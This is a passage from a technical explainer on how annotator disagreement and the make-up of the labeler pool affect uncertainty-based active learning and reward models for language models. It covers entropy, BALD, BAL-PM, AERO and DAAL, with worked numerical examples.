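If the population is 30 percent A and the pool is 50 percent A, labels from A get a weight of 0.6 and labels from B get 1.4. The weighted share of "yes" labels on contested comments is then 0.45, which matches the population. To correct both problems, a developer would multiply the two kinds of weight.

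Eckman and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 tweets, each with 12 simulated labels. Half of the simulated population was 5 to 30 percentage points more likely than average to call a tweet offensive, and the other, lenient half was less likely by the same amount. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on a balanced pool and on pools with too many lenient annotators. In the most skewed pool, lenient annotators gave nine of each tweet's 12 labels, which by the mixture formula lowers the expected share of "offensive" labels by 2.5 to 15 points.

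The skewed pools made the model's probabilities less accurate as estimates of how many annotators would object, and the error grew with the gap between the two types. But the F1 score, which depends only on whether the model picks the right label, barely changed, so a developer who checked only F1 would not have noticed the imbalance. Duplicating labels from the underrepresented type brought the error back to about the level of the balanced pool.

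Eckman and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at tweets that 40 to 60 percent of annotators had called offensive. They had expected the pool to have its largest effect on these tweets. It's a little surprising that F1 did not fall there, since a shift of 10 points can reverse a close majority, but with only 267 such tweets, the test could have missed a real difference.

The method worked less well for hate speech. It did not improve the results across all tweets, probably because so few labels were positive, though it seemed to help on the tweets annotators disagreed on most. The method also relies on the annotators from a small group being typical of that group, because duplicating three people's labels doubles the weight of their personal quirks.

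### What a reward model averages

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's group and the instructions the annotator followed.

The researchers tested the effect of mixed instructions by training three reward models. The first learned from labels that favored helpful answers, the second from labels that favored harmless ones, and the third from both. The language model GPT-3.5 supplied many of the labels so that the type of prompt would not reveal which instruction applied. The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and checked whether each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The helpfulness model did so for 52 percent of the prompts,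 the harmlessness model for 4 percent, and the combined model for 25 percent, about halfway between the other two.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved what kind of average a reward model computes. Suppose annotators compare answers a and c a total of n(a,c) times, and a wins a share p(a,c) of those comparisons. When the Bradley-Terry scores fit the data as well as possible, every answer a satisfies

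Σ n(a,c) × P(a preferred to c) = Σ n(a,c) × p(a,c)

The sums run over all other answers c, and P is the Bradley-Terry probability. The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for a, and the right side is its actual number of wins.

If annotators compare every pair equally often, n is the same for every pair and drops out. Each answer is then compared with the same alternatives, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score. The model therefore ranks answers by average win rate, known in voting theory as the Borda count. This ranking tends to favor answers that most people find tolerable over answers that some people love and others hate.

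The proof assumes that the developer chooses pairs uniformly at random. Halpern and colleagues give a version in which some answers can appear more often than others, as long as the two answers in each pair are drawn independently. Uncertainty sampling violates that condition too, because it pairs answers that are close. The equation above still holds, but n now varies between pairs, and the answers are not all compared with the same alternatives. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, see no obvious way to extend the Borda result to such pairs.

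### How the choice of pairs moves the tipping point

The equation can still be solved for small cases. One such case has three answers to a political question: one partisan, one balanced and one evasive. People who share the partisan answer's view rank it first, and everyone else ranks it last. In both groups, 90 percent prefer the balanced answer to the evasive one.

If supporters make up 60 percent of the pool, the win rates match an example in Siththaranjan and colleagues' proofs. The partisan answer wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each of the others. The balanced answer wins 40 percent against the partisan one and 90 percent against the evasive one, for an average of 65 percent. So when annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the balanced answer gets the highest score.

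Uncertainty sampling would tend to skip the comparison between the balanced and evasive answers, since a 90 percent win rate is the most lopsided of the three. Let k be how often annotators see that pair relative to each of the other two. Setting the scores of the partisan and balanced answers equal and solving for the share of supporters gives

tipping point = (0.5 + 1.4k) / (1 + 2k)

| Comparisons the developer collects | Supporters needed for the partisan answer to rank first |
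|---|---|
| All three pairs equally often | 63% |
| Balanced against evasive half as often | 60% |
| Balanced against evasive a tenth as often | 53% |
| Balanced against evasive never | 50% |
| All pairs equally often, with a near-copy of the evasive answer added | 70% |

With 60 percent supporters in the pool, a developer who collects all pairs equally gets a reward model that favors the balanced answer. If the developer mostly skips the lopsided pair, the same annotators produce a model that favors the partisan answer. Selection did not move the tipping point for yes/no labels, but it can for comparisons, because each answer's score also depends on how it did against other answers.

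The last row has a different cause. Adding a near-copy of the evasive answer gives the balanced answer another comparison that it usually wins, which raises its average. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that standard reward learning is sensitive to such near-copies. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so a developer could easily create this effect by accident.

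The choice of pairs matters in this way only when people's preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when they don't fit, the best-fitting reward model depends on how the developer samples answers. If they did fit, unlimited labels would produce the same scores whichever pairs the developer favored. But a divided pool makes a poor fit likely because, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out, a formula that describes every individual may fail to describe the population.

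Training the language model can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behavior. With 60 percent supporters and equal comparisons, the balanced answer leads by about 0.15 points. When annotators see the lopsided pair a tenth as often, the partisan answer leads by 0.27. Under the standard training objective, training multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by exp(β × lead), where β is how strongly the developer pushes toward high scores. If β is 10, the ratio shifts about fourfold toward the balanced answer in the first case and about 15-fold toward the partisan answer in the second.

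A group can also gain influence beyond its share by misreporting its preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count. Suppose supporters are 60 percent of the pool and all claim to prefer the evasive answer to the balanced one. The balanced answer's average win rate then falls from 65 to 38 percent, and the partisan answer ranks first even though annotators compare all pairs equally often.

### When a few annotators decide the order

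The selection of comparisons can even make the order of two answers depend on a tiny part of the pool. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, a, b and c. Most people love c, like a slightly and get nothing from b. A small minority loves b and gets nothing from the other two. Nearly every comparison involving a or b pairs it with c.

Suppose the minority is 3 percent of the pool, and an annotator who values one answer highly and another not at all picks the first more than 99 percent of the time. Then b beats c in 3.6 percent of comparisons and a beats c in 3.2 percent. The reward model therefore scores b above a, although people asked to choose between a and b directly would pick a about 71 percent of the time. Reducing the minority from 3 percent to 2 percent of the pool would put a above b.

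Uncertainty sampling would probably avoid this mistake, since it favors comparing a with b over comparisons that c nearly always wins. The danger is greater with rules that repeatedly compare answers with a strong favorite. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that shows new and highly ranked models to voters more often. They prove that when a developer chooses pairs in a correlated way, there is no limit to how much worse the winning answer can be for the average person than the best available one. This is a worst-case result, and they do not estimate how often anything like it happens.

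### Minorities too small to cause uncertainty

Suppose that 200 of the 9,000 ordinary comments mock a group that makes up 5 percent of the population and whose members are spread evenly across A and B. Every member of the group finds these comments unacceptable, and everyone else accepts them. The chance that an annotator answers "yes" is therefore 0.95, the same as for comments that nobody much minds but annotators occasionally mislabel.

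The gap between this minority and everyone else is 100 points, the largest possible. But the entropy of the prediction is only 0.29 bits, compared with 0.99 for the comments that divide A and B. Uncertainty sampling therefore selects the comments that separate this minority from everyone else only after it has run out of more evenly divided ones.

If the minority is missing from the pool, every label on these comments is "yes" and the entropy falls to zero. The model then becomes most confident on comments where the missing group would have disagreed. Doubling the group's share to 10 percent of the pool raises the entropy to 0.47 bits, still less than half that of the contested comments. The group would have to make up 45 percent of the pool to match them.

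Leaving out a larger group has the same effect, but weaker. If all annotators came from A, the chance of a "yes" on the original contested comments would be 0.80, and the entropy would be 0.72 bits instead of 0.99. The make-up of the pool therefore affects both which items the loop selects next and the labels they receive.

Adding some random selection helps only a little. If the developer chooses 100 of the 1,000 comments at random, about two of them will be among the 200 that mock the minority. There is about a 10 percent chance that a member of the minority labels at least one of those two. Even then, the model would be trained on a single "no" that looks like a labeling mistake.

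Comparisons also don't record how much a person's preference matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 20 percent of users gain 10 units of benefit from the information and the rest lose one unit. The average user gains 1.2 units, but an answer that mentions the grant loses 80 percent of its comparisons, so training makes the chatbot mention it less.

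Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not show whether an answer benefits users on average. If half of users gain three units from an answer and half lose one, the average is a gain of one, but if half gain one and half lose three, the average is a loss of one. Both cases produce an even split, so uncertainty sampling would send both to annotators. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a proof that average benefit cannot be recovered when each person makes only one comparison. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in the population, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences.

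Giving more weight to strong feelings also has risks. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". An annotator who knew that stronger feelings counted for more would also have a reason to exaggerate.

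## Separating ignorance from disagreement in the uncertainty score

When annotators are closely divided on an item, uncertainty sampling can keep selecting it for labeling even after the model has learned exactly how they divide, because the prediction stays near 0.5 and the entropy stays near its maximum. A developer could avoid this by selecting items for their epistemic uncertainty, which more labels can remove, and ignoring their aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain. This requires a way to separate the two in the uncertainty score.

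### The BALD score

In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) derived the best-known split of the uncertainty score. The disagreement in the name of their score, BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement), is between versions of a model, not between people.

Many different settings of a model's parameters may fit the labels collected so far. Write θ for one such setting and H(θ) for the entropy of the whole range of plausible settings. A useful label narrows that range, so an item's value is the expected fall in entropy:

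value = H(θ) − average over possible answers y of H(θ after seeing y)

This is hard to calculate, because a model can have billions of parameters and the developer would have to update it for every possible answer to every item. But the quantity is also the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, and mutual information is symmetric. What the answer would reveal about the parameters equals what the parameters would reveal about the answer. The value can therefore be rewritten using only the entropy of predictions:

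BALD = H(y) − average over θ of H(y given θ)

Developers often train an ensemble, a set of models that differ in their starting values or training samples. The entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction measures total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members' individual predictions estimates the aleatoric part, and the difference between the two estimates the epistemic part.

Two items can have the same total uncertainty but very different shares of ignorance and disagreement. Uncertainty here is in nats, with a maximum of 0.693 for a yes/no label.

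| Members' predictions of "yes" | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 0.5 | 0.6931 | 0.6931 | 0 |
| Half say 0.05, half say 0.95 | 0.6931 | 0.1985 | 0.4946 |

Uncertainty sampling ranks these items equally. BALD gives the first a score of zero because every member assigns the two answers equal probability. It gives the second about 0.495 because the members are confident but split evenly between opposite answers, so half of them must be badly wrong.

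Houlsby and colleagues compared selection by total entropy with BALD on artificial data that had a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. Entropy performed poorly, and BALD did well. On many of their real datasets, entropy did as well as BALD, which they took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. Labels on value questions vary much more, so the choice between entropy and BALD should matter more for them.

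### How BALD treats a divided item

BALD's formula doesn't entirely avoid contested items. Suppose a model assigns the same share of "yes" answers to all jokes of a certain kind, and its prior weights every possible share equally.

| Labels so far | Entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 5 "yes", 5 "no" | 0.693 | 0.040 |
| 10 "yes", 0 "no" | 0.287 | 0.035 |
| 50 "yes", 50 "no" | 0.693 | 0.005 |
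| 100 "yes", 0 "no" | 0.055 | 0.004 |

After 100 labels, the evenly divided jokes have more than 12 times the entropy of the unanimous ones but nearly the same BALD score. With n labels, BALD is roughly 1/(2n) regardless of how people split, so it mostly measures how few labels the model has.

The factor p(1 − p), which makes near-even items look informative, has not disappeared. When the members' predictions are close together, BALD is approximately

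½ × p(1 − p) × variance of the members' scores

If the members' scores vary equally on two items, BALD still prefers the one nearer to 0.5. But labels on items near 0.5 also reduce that variance fastest, and in the example the two effects cancel out.

BALD can therefore still select many contested comments. If the model treats the 1,000 contested comments in the earlier collection of 10,000 as one kind and the rest as another, BALD will give each kind about the same number of labels. Of 1,000 labels, about 500 would go to contested comments, compared with 100 under random selection and 700 with very good uncertainty scores. The make-up of the annotator pool would still affect the labels about five times as much as under random selection. BALD improves on entropy because it eventually stops favoring contested comments, whose entropy never falls.

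### What the model knows about the annotator

The model's inputs also affect whether more labels can remove a disagreement. Suppose group A accepts a joke 95 percent of the time, group B accepts it 5 percent of the time, and each group supplies half the labels. With enough labels, every ensemble member given only the text will learn to predict 0.5, so BALD falls to zero and all 0.693 nats of predictive entropy look irreducible.

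If the developer records each annotator's group and gives it to the model, the model can learn to predict 0.95 for group A and 0.05 for group B. Each of those predictions has an entropy of only 0.199 nats. The other 0.495 nats are the mutual information between the label and the group, not randomness. The arithmetic is the same as for the second item in the first table, with groups in place of ensemble members.

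Until the model has learned which group accepts the joke, this part of the uncertainty can also raise the BALD score. If half the members predict that A will accept it and B will reject it, and the other half predict the reverse, the score is 0.495 for an annotator from either group. The loop would then request labels that the text-only version had scored as useless.

Two papers on the theory of uncertainty recognize this dependence. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) notes that aleatoric uncertainty can arise when the inputs are not sufficient to explain the outcome. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) similarly lists "a lack of informative features" as a source.

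The gain is much smaller with realistic groups. In the earlier example, 56 percent of group A and 46 percent of group B would remove the joke, so knowing the group reduces the uncertainty by less than 1 percent.

Knowing the individual can help far more. Suppose half of all annotators firmly accept the joke, half firmly reject it, and everyone slips 10 percent of the time. Given each person's view, a model's uncertainty would fall from 0.693 nats to 0.325, all of it from slips, so 0.368 nats would be learnable. That fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that annotator ID numbers improved predictions much more than demographic profiles did. But the model has to learn each person's view from their labels, which it can't do for users who have never labeled anything.

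A text-only model's aleatoric score rises when annotators hold different values, but also when they make careless mistakes, when the instructions are ambiguous, and when items differ in ways the model can't detect. A high score therefore doesn't establish that annotators' values differ.

### Tests on human preferences

In the first test of these methods on a language reward model, none did significantly better than random selection. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) used a set of 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Each selection rule chose 4,096 of them, at each step picking the most informative of 16 random candidates. One rule was ordinary uncertainty sampling. Another, closely related to BALD, picked the pair on which the ensemble members' predictions varied most. A third picked an ensemble member at random and chose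 the candidate to which that member gave the highest reward.

Gleave and Irving suspect that uncertainty sampling failed because aleatoric uncertainty differed greatly between pairs and was often large enough to obscure the epistemic part. That doesn't explain why the ensemble's variance failed too. To investigate, they trained a reward model on all the comparisons and used it in place of the annotators, so they knew the exact probability behind every label. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its actual error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 0.36 corresponds to about 13 percent of the variation in error.

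This probably happened because the members all started from the same pretrained language model and so were too similar. Starting from a pretrained model greatly reduces the number of labels a developer needs, but it also leaves the members with many of the same blind spots. They can then agree on a wrong answer, and BALD will give the question a low score.

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) used the same data and identified a second problem with BALD. BALD assumes that the model updates after every label, but labeling projects collect labels in batches. If a model is uncertain about one Reddit post, it is probably uncertain about many pairs of summaries of that post, and BALD may select them all. In the paper's experiments, only about 70 percent of the prompts in a typical BALD batch were distinct.

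Their method, BAL-PM, adds a term for variety:

score = BALD + β × entropy of the selected prompts

The weight β sets how much variety matters. To estimate the second term, the method uses a language model's internal features to represent each prompt as a point. A prompt scores higher if its neighbors are far away and few of them have already been selected.

BAL-PM needed 33 percent fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences equally well on the Reddit posts, and 68 percent fewer on news articles, which were not in the training pool. BALD alone beat random selection on the news articles but not on the Reddit posts. BAL-PM's savings on the Reddit posts stayed about the same when the underlying language model was increased from 7 billion to 140 billion parameters.

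These results show that a rule based partly on epistemic uncertainty can reduce the number of labels needed on real human preference data. They don't show whether the selected pairs were less contested. The variety term doesn't depend on the answers or the labels, so it doesn't select for or against disagreement, though it would stop a batch from filling up with one divisive topic.

Selecting prompts for variety has its own weakness, which Melo and colleagues call the noisy-TV problem. The name comes from research on exploration, where a program that seeks novelty can get stuck watching random static on a television. Nonsensical prompts may be far from one another in the model's features, so BAL-PM could give them high scores even though the model would learn very little from their labels.

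### A useful split that selected badly

Estimates of the two parts can also differ in quality. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, the study of 28 emotion categories in Reddit comments, used 30 sampled versions of a model's final layer to separate them. The correlation it found between uncertainty and annotator disagreement was for the aleatoric part. Across emotions, this correlation was 0.49 with label shares and 0.56 with single labels, compared with 0.29 and 0.36 for an ordinary ensemble of five. On a second set of comments, the new method's correlations fell to 0.34 and 0.42.

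Yet selecting comments by the epistemic part, using BALD, worked much worse than selecting them by entropy or at random. After 20 rounds of 500 comments each, three BALD runs reached accuracies of 0.297, 0.084 and 0.201, while entropy and random selection both reached about 0.46.

The study attributes the collapse to rare emotions. The training data has 4,130 comments labeled with admiration but only 77 with grief. BALD tends to select the kinds of items that have few labels, and nothing in its selection rule prevented it from filling a whole batch with them. Melo and colleagues found the same weakness in preference data, but the results were more severe here. Methods that build varied batches might avoid the problem, but this study did not test them.

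The aleatoric estimates also looked better by category than on individual comments. On 1,544 comments where the first three annotators had disagreed, the new method's predictions were further from the annotators' actual split than the ordinary ensemble's, because the new method gave almost no probability to some minority labels. A developer could use such a model to identify emotions that tend to divide people and still miss the individual comments that divide them.

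### Doubts about the split itself

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes the entropy split as arguably the most common entropy-based approach to measuring predictive uncertainty, but notes that Wimmer and colleagues have challenged it. They argue that the two terms do not measure what their names suggest, though they do not dispute the mathematics.

The first row of the table of jokes is one of Wimmer and colleagues' examples. The model has no labels, so its uncertainty should be almost entirely epistemic. But BALD is only 0.193 nats, and the formula classes the other 0.500 nats as aleatoric. BALD reaches its maximum of 0.693 only when half the ensemble is certain of "yes" and half is certain of "no". Wimmer and colleagues conclude that BALD measures conflict between hypotheses better than it measures ignorance.

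The aleatoric term can also be unreliable, because it averages over the model's current beliefs, which may be wrong. When the researchers trained image classifiers on more and more data, they expected the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty to approach its true value from below. In three of four cases, it instead started high and fell, because some of the uncertainty that first looked irreducible was ignorance that more data removed.

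Wimmer and colleagues also question whether epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. Before any training, total and epistemic uncertainty should ideally both be at their maximum. If the parts must add up on a common scale, aleatoric uncertainty would then have to be zero, even for a question that divides people evenly. They suggest that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

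Training a single model to report a range of plausible probabilities, instead of training an ensemble, takes less compute. A narrow range indicates high confidence. Bengs and colleagues prove that the usual ways of training such models do not produce faithful ranges. For a fair coin, a model that predicts 0.5 has an average log loss of 0.693. If training averages the loss over the reported range, a model that spreads its estimates evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 has an average loss of 0.721. Training penalizes the spread whether the data contain ten tosses or a million, so it pushes the model toward complete certainty.

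Developers can add a penalty for overly narrow ranges, but the penalty's strength largely determines how much uncertainty the model reports. In simulations, a weak penalty produced complete certainty after ten observations, and a strong one left considerable uncertainty after 100,000.

These proofs do not cover ensembles, but Bengs and colleagues argue more broadly that epistemic uncertainty has no true value in the data, because it depends on the model and its assumptions. This applies to ensembles too. A more flexible model has higher epistemic uncertainty, even with the same labels. Disagreement between people is easier to check, since a developer can ask 20 annotators about the same item. Some selection rules use such labels to predict disagreement directly.

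### Discarding pairs that look ambiguous

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses the split between ignorance and disagreement to decide which comparisons to exclude. The system trains a language model while collecting preference labels. In each round, the language model writes 20 answers to each prompt, and an ensemble of 20 reward models scores them.

1. Each ensemble member votes for its favorite answer. The entropy of the votes measures how much the members disagree about the prompt.
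2. An automatic threshold divides the prompts into two groups. Those with high vote entropy go to a labeler, and the rest get a label from the ensemble.
3. The system excludes any pair of answers for which the members' average entropy is above 0.6. If all members give the same probability, this means any probability between about 0.29 and 0.71.
4. It chooses one of the remaining pairs for each prompt. If no pair remains, it drops the prompt.

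On the smallest language model tested, AERO used about 27,000 labels per run, compared with 45,000 for the closest earlier method and 64,000 for one that labels every prompt. Its final quality was about the same as the earlier method's. Sending the same share of prompts to the labeler at random gave worse results, so the votes carried useful information.

But votes also discard how strongly each member prefers an answer. If ten members slightly prefer one answer and ten slightly prefer another, the vote entropy is the same as if both sides were certain. Houlsby and colleagues had warned that, for this reason, selecting by votes can have the same flaw as selecting by total entropy. The first step may therefore pick prompts with two closely matched answers, and the third step may then exclude the comparison between them. Still, pairs sent to the labeler had about twice the BALD score of the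 others, which suggests that the votes partly tracked epistemic uncertainty.

The labeler in these experiments was another reward model that always gave the same label to the same pair, so there was no human disagreement for the filter to remove. The pairs the filter excluded as "intrinsically ambiguous" all had a fixed label that the ensemble had not learned to predict.

The timing also suggests this. The filter dropped the most examples just after the researchers switched it on, following eight rounds of training. By about round 30, it was dropping five to ten per round. Singhal and colleagues explain the early peak partly by the ensemble's lack of training, which fits the confusion of ignorance with disagreement that Wimmer and colleagues describe. They also suggest that the language model learned to write answers that were easier to tell apart. In this setting, the filter reduced the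 number of training examples by about 5.5 percent and seemed to improve results slightly.

The same filter could remove much more when humans label value questions. For the prompt about physically disciplining a pet, the important comparison is between an answer that rejects the practice and one that explains how to do it. If the ensemble has learned that people split 60 to 40 on that pair, the filter excludes it. The prompt would stay in the training data, but only in comparisons that don't divide people, such as a clear refusal against a garbled one. The finished model would still have to choose between rejecting the practice and explaining it, based on whatever it had learned from other comparisons.

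The make-up of the pool would also affect what the filter removes. In the earlier example, 80 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B accept a contested comment. If the pool is half A and half B, a well-trained ensemble predicts 0.55 and the filter excludes the comment. If everyone in the pool is from group A, the prediction is 0.80, the entropy is 0.50, and the comment stays in with a label that is usually "yes". The filter would protect the model from a one-sided answer only if the pool already included both sides.

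Real reward models may not be accurate enough even for that. The ones Zhang and colleagues trained were about as confident on divided pairs as on agreed ones. Trained on majority labels, the models were confident enough that many divided pairs would probably pass the filter. Trained on every label, their average confidence on both kinds of pair fell inside the excluded range, so the filter might discard agreed pairs about as often as divided ones.

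Recording who gave each label would change the result again. A text-only model predicts 0.5 for the joke that 95 percent of A and 5 percent of B accept, so the filter removes it. If the model also receives the annotator's group as input, it predicts 0.95 or 0.05 depending on the group, and the filter keeps the joke.

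## Selection rules that take disagreement into account

A developer who can estimate which items divide people still has to decide how many labels to collect for them. The developer could avoid these items because their labels seem unreliable, or label them only until the model's predictions are as spread out as people's answers. The developer could also seek them out, which uncertainty sampling does whenever the model is more uncertain about items that divide people.

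### Contested items as a source of error

*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) shows the reasoning behind the first policy. Its method gives each item an expected error rate, which rises with the entropy of the model's prediction and falls with the labeler's accuracy, and uses these rates to match items with labelers.

Some evidence suggests that people make more errors on high-entropy items. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, had nine or ten crowdworkers sort 3,000 texts from each of three collections by topic. A label counted as correct if it matched the collection's own label. On news articles, about 71 percent of the labels were correct with random selection and 66 percent with entropy selection. The figures were 72 and 67 percent for consumer complaints, and 57 and 50 percent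 for film plots. Randomly assigned workers labeled the texts in both cases, so the texts chosen by entropy were probably harder for people too.

On a value question, however, this "error rate" would include everyone who disagreed with the reference label. Even the topic labels have this problem. Nine of ten workers filed a sentence about currency traders' view of the dollar under "Business", but the collection's label was "World". On 89 of the 3,000 news texts, every worker disagreed with the collection's label.

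Gruber and colleagues argue that entropy sampling is unsuitable when people have legitimate reasons to differ. High entropy can then be part of the task, so choosing items to reduce it makes little sense. They also object that standard rules leave out the option of labeling an item several times, although a developer needs repeated labels to learn how people divide on it. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but they point to one method that follows the second policy.

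### Matching the model's spread to people's

Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé (2023), in *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?*, introduced Disagreement Aware Active Learning (DAAL), a method for predicting the share of annotators who would give each label, using as few labels as possible. Collecting fewer labels would save money and reduce how much hateful material annotators have to read.

DAAL selects items for which the model's uncertainty differs most from the annotators' disagreement. The four invented comments below show the possible combinations, with entropy in bits.

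| Comment | Model's prediction of "remove" | Annotators who would remove it | Difference in entropy | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An advertisement for fake watches | 0.95 | 95% | 0 | No more |
| An insult in a dialect the model handles badly | 0.55 | 95% | 0.71 | One more |
| A religious joke that resembles ordinary spam | 0.95 | 55% | 0.71 | Many more |
| A religious joke of a familiar kind | 0.55 | 55% | 0 | No more |

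Uncertainty sampling would select the second and fourth comments, while DAAL would select the second and third. The second comment needs only one more label because nearly everyone gives the same answer, but the third needs several to establish how people divide on it.

The developer doesn't know the annotators' entropy in advance, so DAAL estimates it.

1. Choose a small random sample of items and collect several labels for each.
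2. Calculate the entropy of each item's labels, and train a model to predict this entropy from the text.
3. Train a second model, the task model, on all the labels collected so far.
4. Score every item and select the one with the highest score.
5. Collect one label for that item and go back to step 3.

The score is

score = | entropy of the task model's prediction − predicted entropy of the annotators' labels |

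DAAL can select an item again after it has been labeled. If the predicted annotator entropy is zero for every item, the rule is the same as uncertainty sampling.

### Tests on hate speech and toxicity

Baumler and colleagues tested DAAL on two existing datasets. In Measuring Hate Speech, annotators rated social media comments on several five-point scales, including whether a comment dehumanized people, was disrespectful or called for genocide. The experiments used 17,282 of these comments, with an average of 3.35 ratings each. The other dataset had 20,000 Wikipedia discussion comments with ten toxicity ratings each, and they also tested a version with five ratings each. When a method requested a label, the program returned one of the stored ratings at random instead of asking a new annotator.

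They measured error by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the predicted distribution p equals the annotators' distribution q:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

Here m is the average of p and q, and KL(p, m) is the extra log loss from predicting m when the labels follow p.

On "Dehumanize", DAAL reached a divergence of 0.225 with about 566 labels, while the best of the simpler methods needed 1,022. About 300 of the 566 were for the random sample in step 1, so DAAL chose fewer than half of the labels it used. The table shows the number of labels the other methods needed to match DAAL, as a multiple of the number DAAL needed. The researchers tried each method with one label per item and with several, and the table gives the better result.

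| Rating | Chance that two annotators disagree | Random selection | Entropy sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanize | 69% | 1.80 | Never matched DAAL |
| Respect | 52% | 1.25 | 3.52 |
| Genocide | 37% | Never matched DAAL | Never matched DAAL |
| Toxicity, ten ratings | 52% | 1.46 | 0.97 |
| Toxicity, five ratings | 52% | Never matched DAAL | 0.90 |

DAAL did slightly worse than entropy sampling on both versions of the toxicity data. Across the five rows, the best alternative needed on average at least 1.23 times as many labels as DAAL, but without "Dehumanize" the average would be about 1.09.

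Entropy sampling did clearly worse than random selection on "Dehumanize", where annotators disagreed most. According to the main text, it did better than random selection on "Genocide", where they disagreed least. In the appendix, however, random selection reached the same accuracy and divergence on "Genocide" with fewer labels, and entropy sampling had a strong advantage only on macro F1, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. Baumler and colleagues attribute this to how few comments in the data were genocidal.

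A better test of whether disagreement was the cause used "Respect" alone. With all the comments available, random selection beat entropy sampling. When the researchers kept only comments on which annotators were unanimous and collected all of each comment's ratings at once, entropy sampling did better.

But the amount of disagreement can't fully explain these results. Two annotators were about equally likely to disagree on "Respect" and toxicity, yet entropy sampling did worse than random selection on one and better on the other. The spread of ratings may have mattered, since most toxicity ratings were either neutral or toxic, while "Respect" ratings covered the whole scale. Gruber and colleagues' conclusion that entropy sampling is unsuitable therefore looks too general, though the risk they describe is real.

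On "Respect", training on majority votes instead of individual ratings worsened the divergence by 6 percent with random selection and 14 percent with entropy sampling. By the end of training, the choice of labels mattered more than how the comments were selected.

On the toxicity data, DAAL at first mostly chose comments on which it expected annotators to agree but the task model was unsure. Later it favored comments on which the model seemed too confident. In the second half, about two-thirds of the labels went to comments that already had one. DAAL therefore selects contested items more often late in the process, and it should select them less often once the model's entropy matches the annotators'.

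### What a difference in entropy leaves out

Entropy measures how evenly people divide but not which side has the majority. If the model predicts that 5 percent of annotators would remove a comment when 95 percent actually would, both entropies are 0.29 bits and the score is zero. DAAL would never select the comment, although the model is badly wrong. Uncertainty sampling would miss it too, but random selection would sometimes include it.

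The estimate of disagreement also depends on how many labels each item has in the first step. Suppose people split evenly on a yes/no question, so the true entropy is one bit. Three labels will be unanimous a quarter of the time, and measured entropy will average only 0.69 bits. The average rises to 0.83 bits with five labels and 0.92 with ten. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) notes that several well-known methods for preserving disagreement do not address this downward bias.

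The bias makes DAAL treat a correct prediction of an even split as too uncertain. With three labels per item, such a prediction would score about 0.31 instead of zero, so the loop could keep selecting the most contested items. Baumler and colleagues found that five labels per item were generally enough to train the entropy predictor on the toxicity data, and they suggest five as a reasonable cap on labels per item in a real project.

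The method can only work if the text contains signs of disagreement. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) describes research on predicting disagreement from text as relatively scarce. Disagreement about hate speech is one of the easier kinds to predict. Ni and colleagues trained small models on label shares, and these had almost no success at predicting disagreement about pairs of chatbot answers. An entropy predictor that performed this badly would give nearly every pair the same value, so DAAL would select the pairs whose model entropy was furthest from that value.

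High predicted entropy may also reflect careless labeling. The creators of both datasets had already checked the ratings for quality, but Baumler and colleagues say a real project would need further steps to make sure the entropy came from disagreement.

They also acknowledge that the annotator pool may not have been diverse enough to test the method fully. In the hate speech data, 67.9 percent of annotators were cisgender, straight and white, while 0.4 percent of the comments targeted that group. The Wikipedia data had no demographic information. If the people a comment targets are missing from the pool, DAAL may predict near-total agreement and collect no more labels.

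Even when the annotator pool includes both groups, DAAL learns how the pool divides, which may differ from how the population divides. In the earlier example, 55 percent of the pool but 45 percent of the population would accept a contested comment. Both splits have an entropy of 0.99 bits, so they get the same score.

### One label on many items, or several on a few

Repeat labels leave less money for new items. Suppose a developer can buy B labels and collects k of them for each item. Let v be the variance of the "yes" share between items, and w the average variance of answers within an item. If the items are chosen at random, the variance of the estimated overall share is

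(kv + w) / B

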